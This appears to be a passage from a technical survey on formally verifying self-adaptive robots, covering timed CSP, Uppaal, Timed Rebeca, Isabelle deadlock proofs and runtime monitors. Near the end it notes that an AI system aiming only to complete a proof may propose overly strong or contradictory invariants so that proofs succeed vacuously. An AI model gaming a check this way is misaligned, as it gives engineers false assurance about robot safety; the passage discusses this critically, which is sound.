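A deadline check searches for a trace with more *tock* events than the deadline allows. If time stops in the model, no further *tock* can occur, so the model passes the check for every deadline it has not already missed.

If the checker crashed and never gave a verdict, a real planner would wait and miss its deadline. In the model, CHECK does not let time pass without a verdict, so nothing more can happen after ⟨anomaly, tock, tock⟩. This state, in which time cannot advance, is a timelock. The sixth *tock* never comes, so the check succeeds. A timelock also occurs whenever a model contains a deadline it can't meet, such as a `wait(2)` inside an action that has to finish within 1 unit.

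RoboTool generates a separate check for timelocks. Ribeiro and colleagues give it as

`RUN({tock}) ||| CHAOS(E) ⊑F MODEL`

where E is the set of events visible from outside, MODEL is the timed model with all other events except *tock* hidden, and ||| runs two processes side by side without shared events. The specification is always ready for *tock* and may perform or refuse anything else. The planner with the crashed checker fails because it refuses *tock*.

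Divergence can stop time too. Imagine that the modeller forgets to give planning a duration and writes

`MAKE = plan → CHECK`

With *plan* and *rejected* hidden, the planner can repeat its loop using only internal steps, and maximal progress prevents time from passing while it does, so no *tock* can occur between *anomaly* and *accepted*. A planner that may never produce an acceptable plan therefore meets the deadline of 5, and would even meet a deadline of 0. The timelock check misses this because it uses stable failures and the loop has no stable state, but a divergence check finds it.

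The deadline template can cause such a loop by itself. For example, software may accept a battery reading whenever one arrives and spend no time on it. While the readings are visible, time can pass between them, and the model can pass both checks. The template hides the readings, which turns them into internal steps that take precedence over *tock*, so time stops. The standard checks should therefore be repeated on the process that the deadline assertion uses, with the same events hidden.

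### Timed automata for the adaptation loop

Much of the work on timed adaptation uses timed automata instead of CSP. A timed automaton is a state machine with real-valued clocks that all run at the same rate. Guards compare the clocks with constants, and a condition on a state can limit how long the automaton stays there. The usual model checker is Uppaal.

*MAPE-K Formal Templates to Rigorously Design Behaviors for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Iglesia and Weyns, 2015) provides two sets of templates. One describes the components of a MAPE-K loop as communicating timed automata. The other states properties of the loop in timed computation tree logic, which can express what must hold in all executions or in at least one, and by when. In four case studies, final-year Masters students used the templates to design systems, which Luckcuck and colleagues list as traffic monitoring, transportation, an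 outdoor learning robot and a storytelling robot. This is decent evidence that people can learn to use the templates, but not that using them reduces faults in the designs.

*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) has similar templates and shows in more detail what Uppaal checked. A sensor signal activates Monitor in one version of the loop, and a clock activates it at regular intervals in the other. Engineers fill in the signals, guards and functions for their own system. The example is an underwater vehicle that adapts by changing its speed and switching sensors on or off. Its Analyse component uses a verification engine to find which configurations meet the requirements. If none does, or if the engine takes more than 2 seconds, the component selects a speed of zero.

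The team wrote separate automata to imitate the sensors, the verification engine and the parts that carry out commands, and used several versions of them to exercise every path through the loop. Uppaal then confirmed nine general properties, including deadlock freedom, and one specific to the vehicle. In outline, the specific one is:

`A□ (analysing and time > 2 → A◇ (planning and new speed = 0))`

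A□ means "at all times in every execution" and A◇ means "eventually in every execution". The formula uses a clock to detect that the engine is late, but it doesn't limit how long the response may take, so a vehicle that selected zero speed an hour after the timeout would satisfy it. The formula also covers only the speed that the software selects, not whether the vehicle has stopped. Seven of the nine general properties have the same form, such as the property that the loop eventually carries out every plan it makes. So although the model has clocks, the properties set no deadlines. An engineer could add a deadline with another clock that starts at the timeout and must not pass a given value before planning begins.

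### Five robots in Timed Rebeca

Few of these studies compare the model checker's results with the behaviour of a running program. *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for five mobile robots that cross the same floor. ROS 2 is a common framework in which a robot's programs run as separate nodes and exchange messages. Timed Rebeca represents each node as an actor with its own variables and message queue. Its keyword `delay` makes time pass while an actor handles a message, `after` schedules a message for later, and `deadline` sets the time at which a message expires. The robots steer around obstacles and replan their routes, but this is part of their ordinary program, so they aren't self-adaptive in the sense used here.

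The floor is a grid of 50 by 50 cells, each 25.5 centimetres wide. In the model, a robot moves from cell to cell and faces one of eight directions. The team converted speed into time, so a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second reaches the next cell after 510 milliseconds. They checked three properties:

- No two robots ever collide.
- All five robots reach their destinations.
- No robot fails to find a new route more than twice.

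The formula for the second property requires only one execution in which all the robots arrive, but in the English version they must always arrive. As with reachability in FDR, the check tests the opposite of the formula and succeeds when the tool refutes it.

Trinh and colleagues also derived a speed limit from the laser scanner. Crossing a cell should take more than two scan periods, or the robot may outrun its own picture of the obstacles. With a scan every 100 milliseconds, the limit is 1.275 metres per second, and with a scan every 140 milliseconds it is 0.91. They then ran six configurations through the model checker and ran each one five times as a ROS 2 simulation:

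| Scan period | Robot speeds (m/s) | Model checker | States explored | Failed ROS 2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 0.3 to 0.8 | Satisfied | 19,264 | 0 of 5 |
| 100 ms | 0.3 to 0.7 | Satisfied | 20,554 | 0 of 5 |
| 100 ms | 0.4 to 0.9 | Satisfied | 15,747 | 0 of 5 |
| 140 ms | all 0.9 | Collision | 3,074 | 3 of 5 |
| 100 ms | all 0.5 | Collision | 6,816 | 2 of 5 |
| 140 ms | 0.6 to 1.0 | Collision | 1,740 | 5 of 5 |

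In the fifth configuration, every robot keeps well below the speed limit, but all five have the same speed and wait equally long before looking for another route. Trinh and colleagues think this makes them arrive at crossings together. Three of the five simulations went well, so a developer who simulated it only once or twice could easily have missed the fault.

The agreement between model and program is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. A configuration that fails one time in ten would still pass all five runs about 59% of the time. The team had also adjusted the model beforehand, making its grid finer whenever a simulation showed a collision that the model checker had missed. They wrote both the model and the program by hand, compared them through selected tests, and used simulated laser scans.

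Memory also limits the size of the models the tool can check. With ten robots on a larger grid, but routes confined to an area of 50 by 50 cells, the tool explored 434,615 states. Longer routes or more robots exhausted the laptop's 16 GB of memory, mainly because each state includes every robot's full route.

### Model time and real time

These methods represent time differently, which affects what a deadline means. Suppose *tock* marks each second on a clock. An obstacle may appear just after one *tock*, and the reading may come just before the second *tock* after that. Only one *tock* occurs between them, so the detector meets a deadline of one *tock*, although almost two seconds have passed. In general, a deadline of d tocks guarantees a response in less than d + 1 time units.

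A smaller time unit makes the error negligible but enlarges the search. With a unit of one millisecond, a 5-second deadline holds to within a millisecond, but the specification has to count 5,000 tocks. Timed Rebeca avoids much of this counting by jumping to the next scheduled event. Uppaal treats time as dense, meaning that an event can happen at any instant, so the modeller doesn't have to choose a unit small enough to separate two events. It handles whole ranges of clock values at once.

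Dense time is the more natural choice for requirements that combine very short and very long delays. However, a team that models a RoboChart design in Uppaal has to keep the two models consistent. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this for a robot that pushes objects as part of a swarm, and faithful Uppaal versions of the RoboChart diagram needed more states and transitions than the original. They also wanted refinement so that they could later prove that simulation code behaves as its model allows. For a team that already uses RoboChart, tock-CSP is probably the better starting point, with a time unit well below the shortest deadline.

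Neither kind of time measures how long the program takes to run. Somebody entered the 2 tocks for planning into the model by hand. If the planner usually needs 2 seconds but takes 7 for a badly lit screw, the proof still holds for the model, but the robot misses its deadline. Measurements help, but a later run can take longer than the slowest of a thousand measured runs. Ribeiro and colleagues mention GenoM, a framework for robot software that records the worst-case execution time of each function, so that a model checker can test whether all the tasks fit into the schedule. Such bounds are much harder to obtain for a planner that searches for a solution than for a short control routine.

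Running the verified model itself would remove one source of error, a programmer's translation of the model into code. In *ActivFORMS*, a virtual machine directly executes the timed automata of the adaptation loop. However, the virtual machine and any functions that the automata call still need processor time.

The underwater vehicle's timeout deals with the problem more directly, because its loop stops waiting for the verification engine after 2 seconds and nobody has to predict the engine's speed. The engineers have to trust only the timer and the steps that follow it, which are short enough to measure properly. The unscrewing robot could also use a timeout for its planner, lifting the screwdriver and calling a person when the timer runs out.

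## Machine-checked proofs of deadlock freedom

Machine-checked proofs can cover models whose data are too large for exhaustive search. Yan, Ballenghien and colleagues used them to check the planning component of an adaptive TurtleBot and found that the component's first version could deadlock.

### Data that a search cannot enumerate

Suppose an underwater vehicle's software can leave a state by one transition at speeds up to 2 metres per second and by another at speeds of 3 or more. To use FDR, the modeller restricts the speed to the integers from 0 to 4. Each integer enables one of the transitions, so FDR finds no deadlock. At 2.5 metres per second, however, neither transition is possible and the software is stuck. A finer grid of values would reveal this gap but might miss a narrower one, and it would enlarge the search.

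A proof of deadlock freedom would have to establish

`for every real number v:  v ≤ 2  or  v ≥ 3`

This is false, so the proof can't succeed. If the engineer changes the second condition to v > 2, the statement follows directly from the ordering of the real numbers. The argument for infinitely many speeds is no longer than the argument for five.

Counters and lists without an upper limit cause the same difficulty. *Formally Verified Animation for RoboChart using Interaction Trees* (Ye, Foster and Woodcock, 2023) puts the capacity of FDR's cluster version at about 10¹² states after compression, or roughly 10²⁰ before it, and an unlimited counter has more values than that. By contrast, CSP-Prover's *The dining mathematicians* contains a single proof, covering every integer n, that an implementation which depends on n refines a sequential specification and therefore cannot deadlock.

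### CSP as a library of theorems

Yan, Ballenghien and colleagues built their method on HOL-CSP, a library that defines CSP inside Isabelle/HOL. HOL-CSP represents a process by its failures and divergences and defines each operator, such as choice or hiding, as a function on these sets. The laws of CSP are then theorems whose proofs Isabelle has checked. Taha, Wolff and Ye (2020) point out in *Philosophers may Dine* that HOL-CSP allows an infinite set of events, whereas model checkers need a finite one.

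Tej and Wolff, in *A Corrected Failure-Divergence Model for CSP in Isabelle/HOL*, report that their early formalisation exposed an error in how CSP's basic definitions treated successful termination. They corrected the error and used Isabelle to prove the new version consistent.

*The HOL-CSP Project* (Wolff, 2026) reports that the library has since grown to about 50,000 lines and 1,200 theorems. One of these theorems allows any number of similar components to be merged into a single process with a combined state. For the dining philosophers problem, an invariant on that state then proves deadlock freedom for any number of philosophers. Wolff's group also wants to certify FDR's verdicts with proofs in HOL-CSP, which would make up for FDR's lack of a trusted kernel.

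### A way out of every node

The nodes of a RoboChart machine are its states and its junctions, such as the one where it starts. Yan, Ballenghien and colleagues call the machine's transition behaviour deadlock-free under an invariant I if, whenever the variables satisfy I, every node except a final state has at least one enabled outgoing transition whose action succeeds and keeps I true.

Their running example is a robot that moves towards a destination one step at a time. The variable *obs* is 1 if there is an obstacle and −1 if there is none, *pos* is the robot's position, and the constant *dest* is its destination. The machine has five nodes and six transitions:

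| From | Guard | Action | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | none | none | Detect |
| Detect | obs = 1 | none | Stop |
| Detect | obs = −1 | none | Move |
| Move | pos = dest | send *arrival* | Stop |
| Move | pos < dest | add 1 to pos | Detect |
| Stop | none | none | Final |

The invariant is

`(obs = 1 or obs = −1)  and  pos ≤ dest`

and the proof goes through the nodes in turn:

- **Initial:** The only transition has no guard, so it is always enabled. It changes no variable, so the invariant still holds afterwards.
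- **Detect:** By the invariant, *obs* is either 1 or −1, so exactly one of the two guards is true. Neither transition changes a variable.
- **Move:** By the invariant, *pos* is either equal to *dest* or less than it, so again exactly one guard is true. If they are equal, the machine sends *arrival* and changes nothing. If *pos* is less, it rises by 1. Positions are whole numbers, so the new value is still at most *dest*.
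- **Stop:** The only transition has no guard and no effect on the variables.
- **Final:** The machine terminates here, so it needs no further transition.

This argument does not depend on the value of *dest*, while FDR would need a separate check for each destination. It does assume that *pos* and *dest* are whole numbers. If *pos* were 9.5 and *dest* were 10, the next step would take the robot to 10.5. The invariant would then be false, and neither transition out of Move would be possible.

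The proof also doesn't guarantee that the robot reaches its destination. When the machine detects an obstacle, it goes to Stop and then terminates, and the definition of deadlock freedom doesn't distinguish this from reaching the destination.

### Variables that other components can change

A machine like this one deadlocks if another component gives *obs* a value other than 1 or −1. A model of all the components together would show whether this can happen, but its state space would be much larger.

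Yan, Ballenghien and colleagues use assume-guarantee reasoning instead. Each component assumes that the others keep the invariant true and guarantees that its own updates do so too. Although these guarantees depend on each other, the reasoning works if the invariant holds at the start, because some component would have to break it first, and none can do so as long as the others have kept it true.

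A translation program inserts both halves of this contract into the CSP model. After the machine reads the variables, the model continues with

`if I then P else (aviol → Q)`

and before it writes a variable, with

`if I then P else (gviol → STOP)`

P is the machine's normal behaviour. The event *aviol* signals a broken assumption, after which Q returns to the current node and reads the variables again. The event *gviol* signals a broken guarantee, after which the model deadlocks. The model deliberately treats the two differently because only a broken guarantee is a fault in the machine itself, which should make the proof fail.

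As a result, the annotated model can perform *aviol* forever when the real machine would be stuck. A successful proof therefore shows that the machine cannot deadlock if *aviol* never occurs. Someone must still show that the invariant holds initially and that every other component preserves it.

The obstacle detector's printed annotations appear to contain an error. In Move, the machine reads the position a second time just before adding 1, and the guarantee tests the value just read instead of the value about to be written. If the destination is 10 and another component raises the position from 9 to 10 between the two readings, the test succeeds and the machine writes 11. The model then reports a broken assumption at the next reading, although the machine itself broke the invariant. The proof by hand doesn't cover this case because it treats the position as constant during the transition.

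### From nodes to processes

The condition on nodes is easy to apply, but Isabelle needs one that refers to CSP processes. The standard definition of deadlock freedom, refinement of the process DF, is awkward to automate because the specification and the robot's model are both recursive. Yan, Ballenghien and colleagues therefore define a specification that refers to the process under test. In simplified notation:

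`DFI(P) = (⊓ s∈Σ⁺ · s → (P ⊓ SKIP)) ⊓ SKIP`

Σ⁺ is the set of all non-empty finite sequences of events. DFI(P) chooses one of these sequences, performs it, and then either behaves like P or terminates. It may also terminate at once. (The printed formula lacks this last option, but it needs it to accept SKIP, which the standard definition counts as deadlock-free.)

The theorem that makes this useful is

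`P is deadlock-free  if and only if  DFI(P) ⊑FD P`

To prove that P never gets stuck, it is enough to show that P always performs at least one event and then terminates or arrives back at P. The proof is coinductive, which means that it covers one round of the process and reuses the claim for everything after that. Each round must contain at least one event, since otherwise the argument would also work for the deadlocked process STOP, which behaves like itself after doing nothing.

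For a machine with several nodes, "back at P" means back at any of them. In the earlier untimed planner, WAIT, MAKE and CHECK each perform one event and then continue as one of these three nodes, so three short checks are enough to prove it deadlock-free, even though it can run forever.

Isabelle has checked both directions of the theorem. The link between the condition on nodes and DFI is less secure because the paper only sketches its proof. Isabelle's kernel also does not check the program that translates RoboChart into HOL-CSP, so a translation error could result in a correct proof about the wrong model.

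### The automated proof

An Isabelle method called `deadlock_free` carries out the proof in six steps:

1. It applies the coinduction theorem, which leaves one claim about an arbitrary node.
2. It splits this claim into one case for each node. The obstacle detector has five.
3. It replaces each reading of a variable with "for all values of this variable".
4. It adds the invariant to the facts that the proof may use. Where the model contains a guarantee, it must prove that the condition holds.
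5. It rewrites the node's behaviour as a choice between guarded transitions, each followed by a plain sequence of events.
6. It removes the events one by one until the only remaining claim is that the machine has arrived at one of its nodes, which the specification allows.

The sixth step requires a proof that at least one guard is true and that every transition with a true guard leads back to a node. The condition on nodes, as worded, requires only one such transition. The stricter rule is correct, because when two guards are true the machine may take either transition.

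The remaining goals are usually simple arithmetic facts, such as *pos* + 1 ≤ *dest*. Isabelle's built-in tactics prove most of them. Sledgehammer, which sends a goal to external automatic provers, can handle others.

### Guards that miss a case

In *Automating Verification of State Machines with Reactive Designs and Isabelle/UTP*, Foster, Baxter and colleagues (2018) automated an earlier proof that the part of the chemical detector that analyses gas readings is free of deadlock. One state has two transitions, one for "gas detected" and one for "no gas", and the proof depends on these being the only possible status values. Simply adding a third value, such as "sensor fault", without a transition for it would deadlock the machine in that state.

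When `deadlock_free` fails, the engineer can run a second method, `find_counterexample`. It keeps all the nodes together and reduces the problem to a single claim:

`for every node and all values that satisfy I, at least one guard is true`

Two Isabelle tools, Nitpick and Quickcheck, then search for values that make the claim false. For the obstacle detector with no invariant, they found a counterexample at the node Detect with *obs* = 3.

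An FDR counterexample is a path from the start to the fault, but this one is only a combination of a node and some values, which the robot may never reach. The engineer therefore has to find out whether the sensor software can ever write 3. If it can, the machine needs another transition. Otherwise, the invariant should exclude 3.

### The TurtleBot's planner

The most relevant test for self-adaptive robots was the Plan component of the TurtleBot that spins when something blocks part of its lidar. This component, a state machine called MakePlan, has 9 states and 13 transitions. It works out how the robot should rotate, given its sensor data and limits on the rotation rate. The invariant is that the minimum rate does not exceed the maximum:

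`minRotation ≤ maxRotation`

The first proof attempt failed, and the counterexample search then returned minRotation = −1 and maxRotation = 0. These values satisfy the invariant but allow no transition, so the guards were at fault. A tester who thought of rotation rates as positive could easily have missed this combination.

After the team revised the guards, the proof succeeded. The search found a counterexample showing that the corrected machine can still deadlock without the invariant. The result therefore depends on other parts of the robot keeping the two limits in order. Even a brief lapse matters, such as when a component changes the range from 1–2 to 3–4 and writes the new minimum first, leaving the minimum at 3 and the maximum at 2 until the second write.

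The proof also does not show that the repair was sensible, since a new transition that abandoned the plan whenever the minimum was negative would pass the same check. But the case study found a real fault in an adaptation loop and confirmed that the repair removed it, which is more than the published checks of the unscrewing robot show.

The proof still doesn't establish that the whole Plan component is deadlock-free. In RoboChart's formal semantics, a state machine consists of several parallel processes: one for the transitions, one for each node, and others for the memory that holds the variables. The proof covers only the transitions. A state's entry actions belong to the node's process, so a machine that enters a state and waits forever for an odometer reading could still pass. The method also doesn't yet handle states that contain other active states.

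The method also treats every triggering event as available. If Plan is waiting for a verdict and the transition's guard is true, the transition counts as enabled even if the Legitimate step never sends the verdict. The team plans to extend the method to complete machines, controllers and modules, where deadlock-free parts may still block one another.

### The underwater vehicle's safety monitor

The second industrial example is an underwater vehicle that maintains subsea equipment and could collide with it. Its path planning uses machine learning, but a separate safety monitor, the Last Response Engine, does not. The monitor switches between four modes: operator control, normal automatic operation, high caution at reduced speed, and collision avoidance. For instance, it switches from normal operation to high caution if the vehicle's speed is at least 3 and an obstacle is closer than a set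 distance.

The monitor has only 5 states and 18 transitions, but its positions and velocities are real numbers. Yan, Ballenghien and colleagues tried to check it with FDR, using five integers in place of the real numbers, and FDR ran out of memory on a laptop with 128 GB. The Isabelle proof kept the real numbers and took about 4 seconds. It needed no invariant because the guards and the structure of the machine were enough to ensure progress.

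Yan, Foster and Habli (2023) had already proved the same property using a different method in *Automated Compositional Verification for Robotic State Machines using Isabelle/HOL*. They translated the monitor into a Z-Machine, an abstract machine with a set of variables, an initial state and a list of operations, each with a precondition and an update. Every transition in the RoboChart diagram becomes one operation.

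To prove an invariant of a Z-Machine, one shows that the initial state satisfies it and that each operation preserves it. *Unifying Model Execution and Deductive Verification with Interaction Trees in Isabelle/HOL* illustrates this with a buffer that stores its contents in a list and the number of items in a separate variable. Adding an item increases both the number and the length of the list by 1, so the two stay equal. Proving deadlock freedom also requires showing that whenever the invariant holds, the precondition of at least one operation is true.

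For the monitor, this proof took about 20 seconds. The 2026 proof was faster, but newer hardware and software may explain the difference. The change in how variables are treated is more important. Other components cannot change a Z-Machine's variables, so its invariants are proved from the initial state onwards. The newer method lets other components change the variables but has to assume that those changes preserve the invariant.

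Sledgehammer completed the Z-Machine proof in one line, which Yan and colleagues give in their paper on assurance cases. The line uses only the fact that the monitor is always in one of its listed states. This suggests that the proof does not depend on speeds or distances. FDR has to work through combinations of numbers that do not affect deadlock freedom.

It also suggests that the property is fairly weak. Yan, Foster and Habli proved separately that the operator can always request control when the monitor is in another mode. The method treats that request as available, so the request alone is probably enough to rule out deadlock in those modes. A monitor that ignored every obstacle and responded only to the operator could pass the same check.

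Requirements about what the monitor does are harder to prove. One is that the monitor may leave collision avoidance only for operator control. For each such requirement, the 2023 team needed 18 lemmas, one for the initial state and one for each of 17 operations. Some proofs took more than 20 minutes and others timed out. After the team added a lemma that simplified calculations with pairs of numbers, one proof that had timed out finished in about 90 seconds. The 4-second result is therefore a poor guide to proof times for other properties.

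Because the lemmas are separate, Isabelle needs to recheck only the results for one operation when an engineer modifies that transition in the software. FDR would normally have to search the changed model from the start.

### Speed compared with search

Yan, Ballenghien and colleagues timed their method on the obstacle detector, the TurtleBot planner, the underwater monitor and the chemical detector's gas analysis. They ran each proof ten times, restarting Isabelle between runs. The average times ranged from 0.4 to 4 seconds, with an overall average of 1.4 seconds. For the more complex models, such as the TurtleBot's, they report that FDR could be 100 times slower.

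A hundred times 4 seconds is less than seven minutes, so speed alone would not rule out FDR for a machine of this size. The comparison may also be uneven, because the Isabelle proofs cover only the transition process. The paper does not specify whether FDR checked the same process or the complete machine with its nodes and memory, which would be a larger task. The underwater monitor is stronger evidence in favour of proof, because FDR produced no result for it.

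The timings also exclude the human work of finding the invariants, interpreting the TurtleBot counterexample and revising the guards. FDR needs no invariant because it computes which states are reachable. It is therefore often the easier tool to try first for a small machine with finite data, and it can check reachability and timed requirements that this proof method does not cover. Proof is better when the data are real-valued or unbounded, or when the result should hold for every value of a constant.

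### Finding the invariant

The TurtleBot's invariant is easy to guess, but larger machines may need several that depend on one another. Yan, Foster and Habli's tool can infer some simple invariants automatically. In the chemical detector, for example, the gas status is calculated from the sensor readings, and both change in only one transition, so the tool can infer that the status always matches the readings. Users have to supply other invariants themselves, and Yan, Ballenghien and colleagues regard them as part of the design.

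Suggesting invariants for a Z-Machine looks like a good task for AI. The suggestions could be unreliable, because Isabelle would still have to prove that the initial state satisfies the invariant and that every operation preserves it. A wrong suggestion would waste time but could not produce a false theorem. The same is true of AI-written proofs, since Isabelle's kernel checks every step.

Shared variables make the task riskier, because the proof for one component assumes the invariant without proving it. If an AI system proposes that *obs* is both 1 and −1, which is impossible, the proof succeeds for every machine, including one that is permanently stuck. A tool can easily detect this contradiction, but "*obs* is always −1" is consistent and still wrong for any robot that meets obstacles. Invariants that are too strong can make the proof easier, so an AI system whose only objective is to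 complete it may favour them. Engineers can safely use its suggestions only if they also prove that the other components keep the invariants true, or check the invariants while the robot runs.

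## Checking adaptations while the robot runs

If an invariant can't be proved in advance, software can still check it while the robot runs. This is called runtime verification. A program called a monitor compares the robot's events and data with a formal requirement. Software can also check a new plan before the robot acts on it.

### What a check during operation can establish

People who favour runtime checks argue that some changes are impossible to foresee. Kristensen, Wright and colleagues, in *DynSRV*, add that even if engineers could list every adaptation, state explosion would make verifying them all impractical. Aniculaesei, Arnsberger and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, argue that a robot's surroundings are also impossible to foresee in full, because a hospital or a motorway can produce infinitely many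 situations and no design model contains them all. On this view, each plan needs its own check when the planner makes it. That check is also easier in one respect, because for the unscrewing robot it concerns one plan and one screw, whereas a proof in advance has to cover every plan for every screw.

The main objection is that a monitor checks only the current execution. Model checking at design time covers every execution of the model, so engineers can repair a fault before it does damage. A monitor may detect the same fault only when a collision has become unavoidable.

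Aniculaesei and colleagues studied this problem with a simulated delivery robot. They used Uppaal to check that the robot always stops in time for an oncoming obstacle, provided that no obstacle exceeds an assumed top speed. In their simulations, the robot assumed 0.2 metres per second. It starts to brake when the distance to the obstacle falls to

`v·t + 0.2·t + buffer`

where v is the robot's speed and t is its braking time. Suppose v is 0.5 metres per second and t is 2 seconds. Leaving out the buffer, the robot brakes at a distance of 1.4 metres. An obstacle approaching at 0.5 metres per second would require 2 metres, so the robot would brake too late, even if its program matched the verified model exactly.

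Their monitor therefore checks the assumption itself and makes the robot brake when it detects a faster obstacle. In this example, braking helps only if the monitor detects the speed while the obstacle is at least 2 metres away. If the sensors measure speed reliably only up to 1.5 metres, a correct alarm comes too late to help.

The robot also needs a safe fallback after an alarm. The requirement here is passive safety, which means that the robot never collides with anything while it is moving. Stopping satisfies it, although the obstacle may still run into the stationary robot. A drone cannot simply stop its motors, because it would fall. The fallback has to work in every situation in which an alarm may occur, so engineers have good reason to verify it in advance.

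### Two checks before a plan takes effect

MAPLE-K comes from RoboSAPIENS, a European research project on robots that adapt to situations their builders did not foresee. The project checks a new plan twice before it reaches the robot, first in the Legitimate step inside the adaptation loop and then in a separate trustworthiness checker between the loop and the robot's control software.

Legitimate can read the plan, the recorded sensor data and the results of the analysis. The project intends it to use simulation and model checking. For example, before the laptop robot switches tools or applies a different force to a stubborn screw, a simulation should show that the new plan is safe. The project also studies a research ship that became 5 metres longer in a refit, so the old model of its motion no longer fits. Legitimate is supposed to accept a retrained model only if it predicts the ship's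 motion better.

After a rejection, the planner can try again. Baxter and colleagues let Legitimate record why a plan failed so that the planner can use the reasons. Their TurtleBot doesn't need this record because it falls back on a default safe plan. Replanning may produce a better result than the default plan, but it can take a long time and fail again. The default plan avoids this delay, but it must be safe whenever the robot may need it. If the planner can't find an acceptable plan, the project also allows people to install a new version of the managing system.

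Everything the loop sends to the robot must pass through the trustworthiness checker. This includes plans that Legitimate has already approved, because the approval may rest on a false assumption about the robot's situation. Some commands are also experiments rather than finished adaptations. To collect data for its new motion model, for example, the ship has to steer a zigzag course, which is safe only with enough clear water around it. The checker contains monitors for simple rules like this. It may also require a certificate from the loop showing that the necessary verification took place.

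The value of the additional check depends on where its data come from. In the design by Baxter and colleagues, the checker can use values from the loop's Knowledge component. If the map in Knowledge is missing an obstacle, both checks may approve the same dangerous plan. Connecting the checker directly to a bumper or a second distance sensor would make it more independent of Knowledge.

### Changing a monitor without restarting it

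An adaptation may also change what the robot is required to do, and then the monitor has to change too. Restarting the monitor with the new requirement erases what it has recorded so far. Suppose a factory robot needs maintenance at least every 12 hours, and its monitor restarts after 11 hours because the robot has to make a new product. The count returns to zero, so the robot can run for 23 hours without maintenance before the monitor reports a violation.

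*Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements* (Carwehl, Vogel and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for a network of medical sensors. One requirement is that when the central unit requests data, the thermometer replies within 2 seconds and the pulse sensor within 2 seconds after that. The monitor is a small automaton that changes state as the replies arrive and enters an error state if one is late.

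If a doctor adds a glucose sensor, the method inserts another waiting state at the end of the chain. A monitor that has already received the thermometer's reply continues to wait for the pulse sensor. If the monitor were restarted instead, it would wait for the next measuring cycle and leave the rest of the current one unchecked. The change enters the same queue as the sensor events, so it can't take place while the monitor is processing one.

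In tests on an Arduino Mega, a small controller with 8 kilobytes of memory, changing a running monitor took 1.01 milliseconds on average, compared with 5.11 milliseconds for replacing it. Saving about 4 milliseconds hardly matters if requirements change once a day. The more important benefit is that changing the monitor keeps its state.

The monitors classified all 180 test traces correctly when the requirements were fixed. Carwehl and colleagues could not validate the monitors' verdicts in the same way after the requirements changed, because they had no reference for the correct verdicts. The method also offers only five kinds of change, such as adding a reply or altering a time limit, and a person decides which to apply.

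DynSRV, the language that Kristensen and colleagues developed, allows a much wider range of changes. It is a form of stream runtime verification, in which a stream is a sequence with one value per time step and equations compute output streams from input streams. The maintenance requirement could look like this, with one step per hour:

`hours = if serviced then 0 else default(hours[-1], 0) + 1`

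`ok = hours <= 12`

The expression `hours[-1]` refers to the value of `hours` at the previous step. The first step has no previous value, which DynSRV represents as ⊥, and `default` replaces ⊥ with 0.

What is new in DynSRV is that a stream can carry expressions as well as numbers, so the robot or an engineer can send the monitor a new property while it runs. Two primitives put such a property into effect:

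- `defer(p)` is ⊥ until an expression arrives on the stream p. From then on, it evaluates that expression at every step and ignores any later ones.
- `dynamic(p)` evaluates whichever expression arrived most recently.

More exactly, let first(i) and last(i) be the earliest and latest steps, up to step i, at which p carries an expression. Then

`defer(p) at step i = the expression from step first(i), evaluated at step i`

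`dynamic(p) at step i = the expression from step last(i), evaluated at step i`

and both are ⊥ if no expression has arrived. The equations must not contain a circle within a single time step, because the monitor would then need a value in order to compute that same value.

Kristensen and colleagues give an example in which a new rule arrives but has to wait for a suitable moment. The function `when(T)` becomes true once something has arrived on T:

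`R = (when(T) and x == 3) or default(R[-1], false)`

`v = if R then defer(T) else x`

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| T | | `x + 100` | | | |
| R | false | false | false | true | true |
| v | 0 | 1 | 2 | 103 | 104 |

The new rule arrives at step 1, but v follows the old one until x equals 3. The second half of the equation for R then keeps the new rule in force. On a robot, the condition for switching might be that the screwdriver has stopped turning. In a variant with an overlap, v adds the two rules together during the wait, giving 102 at step 1 and 104 at step 2. For true-or-false requirements, "and" could replace the addition, so the robot would have to satisfy both the old and new requirements until the changeover.

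This freedom creates a risk, because a faulty planner could send the monitor a property that is always true. The structure of the equation can limit the damage:

`ok = battery > 30 and default(dynamic(p), true)`

A new property arriving on p can only make this requirement stricter. If the requirement used "or" instead of "and", with `false` as the default, a new property could relax the battery limit, for instance to let the robot help in a fire, but it could also remove the limit entirely.

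Kristensen and colleagues also describe a pattern for testing whether a new property refines an old one, meaning that it is at least as strict. The monitor can test this only on current data. If the old rule set the minimum charge at 30% and the new rule is `battery > 20`, the monitor detects no problem while the battery is at 50%. It detects the problem only once the charge falls to between 20% and 30%, whereas a proof in advance would cover every charge level.

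A new property may also refer to old data that the monitor has already deleted. Keeping all data avoids this but uses more and more memory. Engineers can instead declare in advance how far back new properties may refer, or the monitor can start saving the necessary data when the property arrives. The current implementation does the latter, so a property that compares the motor's torque with its value five steps earlier may have no verdict for the first five steps. If the equation turns a missing verdict into `true`, as the battery equation does, the monitor will report no problem during this gap.

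In the slowest case of the speed test, the monitor processed 100,000 events in under 350 milliseconds, or about 3.5 microseconds per event. The monitor only checked whether two inputs were both true, and it read the data from a file on a computer with a laptop-class processor. The result suggests that monitoring will rarely be the bottleneck, although checking more complex properties on a robot's own computer would take longer.

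### Verifying again after a change

Monitoring follows what the robot does, but a robot can also verify a model of what it might do next. ENTRUST, the method in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, does this for its underwater vehicle. The Uppaal checks of the adaptation loop take place before the mission, but other requirements depend on how fast the sensors work, which may change at sea:

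- The vehicle takes at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements per 10 metres.
- Its sensors use at most 120 joules per 10 metres.
- Among the configurations that satisfy both limits, it uses the one with the lowest cost, a weighted sum of energy use and travel time.

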